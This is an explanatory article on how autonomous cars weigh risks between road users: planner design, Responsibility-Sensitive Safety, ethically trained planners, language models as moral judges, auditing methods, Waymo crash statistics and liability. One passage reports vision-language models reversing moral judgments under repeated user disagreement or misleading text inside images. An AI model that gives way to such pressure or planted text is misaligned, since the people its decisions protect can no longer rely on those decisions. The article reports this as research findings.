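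Being cautious about everything doesn't necessarily make a car safer, even if the car keeps moving. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a language model drive a simulated car on a motorway. At each step, the software gave the model examples from similar traffic. Adding an instruction to drive conservatively raised the share of runs without a collision from 85.5% to 93% in the lightest of three traffic settings, but lowered it from 67% to 55% in the densest. The researchers suggest that the instruction restricted lane changes and acceleration too much. The results varied a good deal between rounds.

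### Where to put the rules

Engineers can build a moral rule into the software in several places.

| Place | How the rule works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost term | The planner adds a weighted harm to each trajectory's score | A large enough benefit can outweigh the harm |
| Hard limit | The planner discards trajectories that break the limit | The car needs a fallback when they all do |
| Separate checker | A second program blocks or replaces the planner's choice | It may block a good manoeuvre |
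| Training reward | Developers score outcomes while the planner learns | Nobody can read the resulting balance off the network |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of hard limits. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye published it in 2017. Volk and colleagues summarise its 34 definitions as five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
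2. Leave other vehicles enough room when you change lanes.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

RSS turns these rules into distances. A car that follows another must keep a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − V² / (2B)

where v is its own speed and V is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes the worst: the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the following car accelerates at a for the response time ρ and then brakes at only b. If both travel at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the gap must be about 13.6 metres.

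An inspector can check such a limit without knowing anything about the planner. But Volk and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on perception, because a car can't keep its distance from a vehicle it hasn't detected. RSS also gives little guidance on sharing risk. In the pedestrian example, the car would probably hit the parked vehicle if it swerved one way and might hit the cyclist if it swerved the other. The fifth rule requires neither swerve, because it counts hitting an empty vehicle as "another collision" just as it does hitting a person. A car that followed RSS alone could therefore brake in its lane, the option with the highest total risk.

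A separate checker can apply RSS or any other limit to a planner too complex to inspect. It should have its own sensor data where possible, or it will miss the same people the planner misses. Its designers also have to decide what happens when it blocks a manoeuvre. Uber's action suppression, which sat in much the same position between the planner and the brakes, blocked the braking.

Weights for sharing small risks belong in the cost function, where the planner can trade those risks off. A cap on the risk shifted onto someone uninvolved works better as a hard limit that a checker can enforce independently.

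### Training a planner with an ethical cost

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built the rules into training with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Their planner earns reward for progress and a steady speed, and must also keep a separate running risk score below a limit. While the score is above the limit, the training increases the penalty for it. The "ethical" version's score combines total risk, inequality and worst harm, as in the Munich planner, while the "selfish" version's score covers only the risk to the car itself.

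Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the researchers replayed the most informative ones more often during training to help the planner learn from them. They trained the planner on 1,300 recorded scenes that Waymo released, then tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk at three cost limits.

| Cost limit | Own car, selfish | Own car, ethical | Others, selfish | Others, ethical |
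|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

A standard planner with no risk cost scored 0.082 for its own car and 0.398 for others. The ethical and selfish versions were both clearly better for other road users. The difference between the two is much less certain, because the spread of the results was about as large as the averages. Li and Okhrin stress that the ethical version was often safer for its own car as well, but at the loosest limit the selfish version was safer for its own car.

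In one scene, a cyclist rode ahead on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. The ethical planner stayed behind the cyclist, while the standard planner and two simplified versions of the ethical planner tried to overtake with very little room.

The simulation gave the car perfect perception. For pedestrians and cyclists, it also used their real future paths with some noise added, information that no car on the road can have. As written, the collision formula gives a probability above zero only if the car's outline overlaps the other road user's expected position, so it would assign zero risk to a pass that misses a cyclist by 20 centimetres.

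The reward also contains moral weights, which a regulator who checked only the ethical cost would miss. The car earns 25 points for reaching its destination, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. Li and Okhrin say they treat all road users equally, which is true of the risk cost but not of these penalties.

### From camera image to steering

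Li and Okhrin's planner still calculates a risk for each person during training. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never do so. If it learns by copying human drivers, it is trained to match their steering, and the cyclist's risk never appears as a separate number that a designer could multiply by 2. If the drivers passed cyclists too closely, the network will tend to do the same.

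Developers can still influence such a network through its training. In a 2024 article, Gros and three co-authors note that even these systems need a goal function while they learn, and that an explicit goal can guide the choice of training scenes, for example by including more school zones. But the effect of a bad example is hard to remove afterwards, because the network has mixed it with everything else it learned.

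The article proposes a hybrid system in which neural networks would recognise objects and predict movements, and an upper layer of explicit models and rules would plan the route and manoeuvres. The upper layer would also contain an ethical goal function, kept separate from the problem-solving software. Engineers would be responsible for how well the car drives, and regulators for what the goal function contains. As an example of explicit planning, the article cites a trajectory planner that assesses risk using a map of traffic concepts. Its developers simulated it in 309 variations of four situations.

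The article acknowledges that explicit rules are expensive to write, prone to error and hard to maintain, and that their combinations multiply quickly. The hybrid also relies on neural networks for perception. If the lower layer had labelled Herzberg a vehicle, the goal function would have weighed harm to a vehicle rather than to a person.

The article's main example of a purely learned system, GAIA-1 by the British company Wayve, shows how a network can model a street but not how Wayve's cars choose a trajectory. The article treats GAIA-1 as the company's driving technology, but by the article's own description, the model predicts and generates video of traffic, having learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London.

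Tesla describes its driving software as end-to-end, while Waymo's software chief has criticised purely end-to-end systems. Neither position shows how much weight the company's cars give to a cyclist's risk.

### Language models as moral judges

Some researchers have tested whether large language models could supply the moral judgment themselves. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of such models on Moral Machine dilemmas and measured how far their preferences on nine factors, such as age and number, were from the human average. The distance shrank by about 21% with each tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially the smaller ones.

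Being close to the human average is a questionable goal for a car, because that average includes preferences for the young and for people of high status. A model that matched the public perfectly on this test would break the German and EU bans on weighting personal characteristics.

A car also has to work from images, and Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* that showing a model a dilemma as an image can change its answer. They gave six models the same dilemmas as text and as pictures in the style of a video game. Given text, one version of Meta's Llama chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten, and 60% of the time when it would save ten and sacrifice one. Given pictures, it chose to act 30 to 35% of the time, regardless of how many people would be saved or sacrificed.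 When the models first described the picture in words and then answered from the description, most behaved much as they did with text.

The models' preferences between kinds of victim also weakened when they were given pictures. A weaker preference based on age would be welcome, but the preference for humans over animals weakened too, which conflicts with the priority for human life. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent about numbers than most, and the larger of two Qwen models did better than the smaller. All six models are well behind the best of late 2026, so newer models may have less of this problem.

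Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 models that accept images. The models often reversed a moral judgment after changes that didn't affect the moral facts, such as repeated disagreement from a user or misleading text inside the picture. A car's cameras will capture text on posters and shop fronts, and none of it should affect whom the car protects.

The motorway tests by Bi and colleagues are closer to driving because the language model chose the manoeuvres. The researchers drew ten principles, such as benevolence and propriety, from 131 Confucian classics, then wrote 135 example cases applying them to traffic. For each decision, the model received the three cases most like the current scene.

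With these examples, the simulated car completed 93%, 86% and 72% of its runs without a collision as traffic grew denser. It completed 85.5%, 77% and 67% when the examples had the same scenes but no principles, and 88%, 72% and 44% when general traffic-safety rules replaced the Confucian principles. The Confucian principles therefore seem to have helped, though the car was slower than with the rival methods.

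Even so, the best version crashed in 28% of the densest runs, each of which lasted only 30 decisions. The scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and a simulator can pause until a language model answers, while a real car keeps moving. For now, these models are better suited to work before the car is on the road, such as searching for situations where a proposed set of weights gives a result people would reject. An engineer can then check each situation without time pressure.

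## Testing the framework and answering for its results

A company can publish equal weights for everyone and still run cars that favour their occupants. The software may overestimate the danger to the people inside, fail to detect some pedestrians, or contain a penalty that nobody thought of as a moral rule. A regulator therefore has to test the cars as well as read the published weights.

### Finding the weight a car really uses

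Testing should start with basic driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also exposed previously unknown dangerous situations, which is a reason for a regulator to generate some scenarios at random instead of relying only on a fixed list.

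Once a car drives competently, an auditor can repeat a scenario and change one thing at a time. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* is a good model. It ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the altruistic and collective planners, at different levels of uncertainty. In every run, it recorded the risk from all perspectives, including any the planner ignored.

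The auditor, with access to the software, can raise the occupant's weight, w, in small steps. In the pedestrian example, the car should switch options when w reaches 0.9 and again at 28.5. If it never switches, some other rule is probably deciding the outcome first.

An auditor can also estimate w without seeing the code. Keep everything else in the example the same, but make the parked vehicle softer or harder so that the occupant's risk in option 2 changes. The car should stop choosing option 2 and turn towards the cyclist when that risk reaches

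0.010 + 0.081/w

With equal weights, this is 0.091. If the car already turns towards the cyclist at about 0.051, it is counting the occupant's risk twice.

The auditor needs independent harm curves for this, because a company could declare a w of 1 and double the occupant's harm values instead.

### Swapping the people in a scenario

An auditor can check whether a car obeys the German and EU bans on weighting personal characteristics by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in one characteristic, such as the pedestrian's age. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The auditor only needs to know how the two answers should relate, not which answer is right.

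*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out four such tests. In the first, the car should drive the same way whoever the pedestrian is, and in the second, it should be less likely to hit a person than a pet. In the third, it should cause no more casualties than there are people in the emptier lane, and in the fourth, it should be more likely to hit people crossing unlawfully than people crossing lawfully. The first test suits an audit best because the law supports it. The last two assume answers to disputed questions, since the German commission could not agree on minimising deaths and no law sets how much less protection people should get when they are responsible for the danger.

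Researchers tried the method on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, with the car going too fast to stop. In one scenario, a woman was in front of the car and a girl was in the left lane, and the car tended to swerve and hit the girl. In another, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar. Neither result proves that the software ranked the victims, because it may swerve left whenever something blocks its path. A tester can check this by swapping the two positions in each scenario and repeating the runs.

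Requiring identical driving is also slightly too strict. A child may walk more slowly than an adult, so a good planner may predict a different path. The tester should first give both pedestrians the same speed, then vary it.

Unequal treatment can also start before the planner is involved. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors missed a 20.14% higher proportion of children than of adults. The gaps by gender and skin tone were only 1.19% and 0.44%, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often than men. These were research models using camera images, so the figures may not apply to a robotaxi with lidar. Still, a car that misses children more often could put them in more danger even if its planner ignores age, so an audit has to test the whole car.

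### Keeping the options the planner rejected

Video of a crash shows what the car did but not what else it could have done. To explain the choice, investigators need a log of every trajectory the planner compared and the weights it used. For each trajectory, the log should include each person's collision probability and harm value, and any limit that ruled the trajectory out. With 100 trajectories and five people, each plan produces 1,000 probabilities and harm values. At ten plans a second and four bytes a value, these take up about 144 megabytes an hour, which is easy to store. The car could keep the last minute and save it permanently after a collision, a hard stop or a sharp swerve.

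Investigators also need the software version, the timing of each step, any messages from remote staff, and the raw sensor data to find anyone the software missed. Germany's Road Traffic Act already requires driverless cars to save data such as position, speed and software version after crashes and near misses, but it doesn't explicitly require them to save rejected trajectories.

An end-to-end network may have no list of rejected options. Investigators can then replay the recorded scene with one change, such as removing a cyclist, and see whether the car steers differently.

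Companies' written accounts are a poor substitute for logs. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the accounts that operators file with the US government. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party. The model classified only 7 of them that way, which Jang attributes to how the operators framed their accounts. Operators also left the airbag out of their accounts in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one went off.

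### What simulation leaves out

An auditor can repeat a dangerous moment thousands of times in simulation without hurting anyone. But simulation can't establish how often that moment occurs on real streets. If the simulated vehicles don't react to the car, it also can't show whether another driver would have braked. And if the simulator uses the same harm curves as the car, errors in those curves will go unnoticed and can make the car look fairer than it is.

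Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids typical human crashes. The study cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have, such as the one in San Francisco in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, because the sample contains only crashes that people caused.

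### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page compares the number of crashes they had with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. In this table, the figures for serious injuries and for all injuries are calculated from the rates and differences published on that page.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
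|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. The comparison covers all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful and competent driver.

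*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is an earlier version of this analysis, published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, and 82% fewer for each of cyclists and motorcyclists. The results have held up as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

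The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

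That sample includes only five crashes with vulnerable road users (one pedestrian, one motorcyclist and three cyclists), which is too few for a reliable comparison with human drivers. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's own figures are better evidence on cyclists because they cover far more miles.

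Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

Injuries are lower partly because the cars are often empty. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and in 31 of them nobody was inside the Waymo. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures anyone. Empty cars don't explain the lower number of pedestrian crashes.

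### Other operators

No other operator publishes enough data to allow the same comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies, including some with a human supervisor, but nobody can turn these counts into crash rates without mileage. Koetsier (2026) reports in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* that Avride, which offers rides through Uber in Dallas, has driven more than two million autonomous miles. Human drivers in the insurers' study would have about three injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of no injury crashes would prove little.

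Jang compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes during turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. The ratio was similar when Waymo was excluded, though much less certain. These results don't measure how often any company's cars crash.

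*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents across all US operators fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The real improvement may be smaller, because the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's market share and the government stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

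In the insurers' study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about six fatal crashes.

If a fleet had no fatal crashes at all, about 136 million miles would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human one. A fleet that has some takes longer to judge. Let r be its true rate divided by the human rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the fleet must drive far enough for human drivers to have about

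N = ((1.96 + 0.84√r) / (1 − r))²

fatal crashes. Multiplying N by 45 million gives the miles.

| True fatal-crash rate | N | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% below human | 8.5 | 390 million | 2 years |
| 50% below human | 26 | 1.2 billion | 6 years |
| 20% below human | 184 | 8.3 billion | 40 years |

The formula is rough when N is small. A 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, summarised in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, similarly put the distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

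Comparing deaths across groups takes even longer. If a quarter of fatal crashes killed a pedestrian, it would take about 4.7 billion miles of driving to detect that those pedestrian crashes had fallen by half. By then, the company would have replaced its software many times, so the result would describe a mixture of old versions. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths. Regulators will have to rely mostly on injuries, near misses and logged risks.

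### Who carries the remaining risk

Suppose human drivers seriously injure 60 people inside their cars and 40 outside, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance injures 2 inside and 18 outside. The total has fallen by 80% and both groups are safer, but people outside now suffer 90% of the injuries. With a different set of weights, the fleet might have injured 6 inside and 10 outside, but a comparison with human drivers can't show whether that was possible.

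Waymo's figures don't suggest that vulnerable road users are worse off. These road users were involved in about 20% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 13% of Waymo's. Rear-end collisions between vehicles made up 17% of the expected crashes and 48% of Waymo's, so much of the remaining danger seems to fall on people inside vehicles. But the federal reports don't show who was injured, so nobody can separate occupants' injuries from other people's.

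We can't infer Waymo's weights from the crash figures either. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner caused 60% less harm to other road users than the planner that ignored risk, although it gave their safety no weight. Avoiding a collision usually protects both sides, so software that gives weight only to the occupant's safety could still make cyclists much safer.

Some people consider these questions secondary because the overall gain in safety is so large. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day. He argues that people hold machines to a double standard, and that more people die because it slows the adoption of safer cars. If he is right, a long delay would probably lead to more deaths than any rule for dilemma cases could prevent.

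This is a strong argument against keeping the cars off the road until everybody agrees on the weights. But a company can change a weight without withdrawing its fleet, so the argument gives little reason not to audit the cars once they are running. A cyclist who is hurt when an equally safe setting would have spared them also has a fair complaint, however safe the cars are on average.

### Who pays after a crash

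After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. A driverless car has no such person, which leaves four parties:

- The maker may be liable if the car or its software had a defect.
- The operator decides where and when the cars run, maintains them and employs the remote staff.
- The owner of a private car has to maintain it and install updates. In Germany, the registered keeper can be liable without being at fault.
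- The insurer may pay first. Under a British law from 2018, it compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

Liability is simpler to assign for robotaxis. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, point out that Waymo deploys its cars only in fleets, so a passenger is a customer, not the operator. An international association of taxi regulators wants operators to be fully liable. Changing Lanes' *‘As Good as Ridehail’ Isn’t Good Enough (But It's Close)* supports this principle because it protects the public and lets companies know what to expect. The victim would not have to work out which supplier wrote the faulty code. The operator would have to pay for a cyclist's injuries as well as a passenger's, so it would have less reason to favour the passenger.

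Full liability can't replace rules about weights, though. Compensation often includes lost earnings, so a planner that minimised payouts would protect high earners first.

Courts also need a standard for judging the software. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* describes a 2017 proposal by Geistfeld to ask how a properly functioning automated system would have behaved, instead of how a reasonable person would have driven. This test works well when the software fails to detect a pedestrian, but it is less useful when the software worked as its makers intended and the victim objects to how it weighed the possible harms.

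### Whether written weights invite lawsuits

Suppose the car in the pedestrian example gives everyone equal weight, swerves left and injures the cyclist. According to its log, hitting the parked vehicle would have put her at no risk and raised the total by only 0.009. In many US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The cyclist's lawyer could argue that capping the risk shifted onto an uninvolved person at 0.05 was such an alternative. The company could use the same log to show that the car chose the option with the lowest total, but a jury might still dislike that the company had accepted her injury in advance as part of a calculation.

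A company might therefore prefer to write nothing down, but its software would still make the same choice, and experts could reconstruct much of the reasoning from the code or from replays. The company would also have no evidence that it had considered the cyclist. Hiding records may soon be riskier in Europe, where a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and requires courts to presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence they have ordered.

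If a regulator set the weights, the company would have a better defence, because it could show that it had followed a public decision. It would still have to answer for a car that perceived its surroundings poorly or did not run the approved version.

### Cases and proposals in late 2026

The federal inquiries into the Santa Monica collision come closest to a current test of how a car balances speed against a child's safety. Another case, about equipment, involves Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin, which Bode reported on Techdirt in September 2026 were under investigation by the US road safety agency. Tesla had put them on the road without going through the exemption process that Amazon's Zoox had completed. The outcome will affect whether companies can decide for themselves that they comply with federal standards, but not how they weigh a cyclist's risk.

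Responsibility for new rules is divided among several levels of government. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) explains that in the United States, the federal government traditionally oversees vehicle safety, states license drivers and local governments regulate road use. In June, *The Wild West era of robotaxis is starting to end* (Vargas, 2026) reported that the first global robotaxi rules set common safety expectations, but companies must still obtain city approvals and meet local rules.

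In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky (2026) calls for rules that also cover "exceptional" situations. He accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road in normal conditions, but asks what it will do when conditions become unruly.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and some asked remote staff for confirmation. Slotkin writes that the requests came faster than staff could clear them, so cars stood still at junctions with their hazard lights on. He also notes that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash. Judged by crash statistics alone, that night would be a success, even if a stationary car had delayed an ambulance. A clear rule could set how long a car may wait for an answer and where it must go if none comes, and an auditor could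 test whether cars follow it.

### A checklist for an independent reviewer

1. Obtain the weights, risk limits, default values and harm curves in writing. Confirm that the cars on the road run the same version.
2. Test ordinary driving in scenarios the company has not seen, on a track as well as in simulation.
3. Change one weight at a time and check that the car's choice switches where the formula predicts.
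4. Estimate the occupant's weight from the car's behaviour, using independent harm curves.
5. Swap pedestrians' ages, genders, skin tones and positions, by day and at night. Check both detection and driving.
6. Add animals, expensive vehicles and possible spills. Check that the car never shifts a substantial risk onto a person to protect them.
7. Take a random sample of logs, including near misses, and recalculate the planner's choice from the stored figures.
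8. Compare predictions with outcomes for each type of road user. Collisions given a 1% chance should happen about 1% of the time.
9. Report injuries separately for occupants, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles, with miles driven and margins of error. Separate empty trips from occupied ones.
10. Find out who pays an injured person, how soon, and whether they can get the log without suing.
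11. Publish the failures, and repeat the relevant tests after every update that could change how the car detects people or chooses a trajectory.
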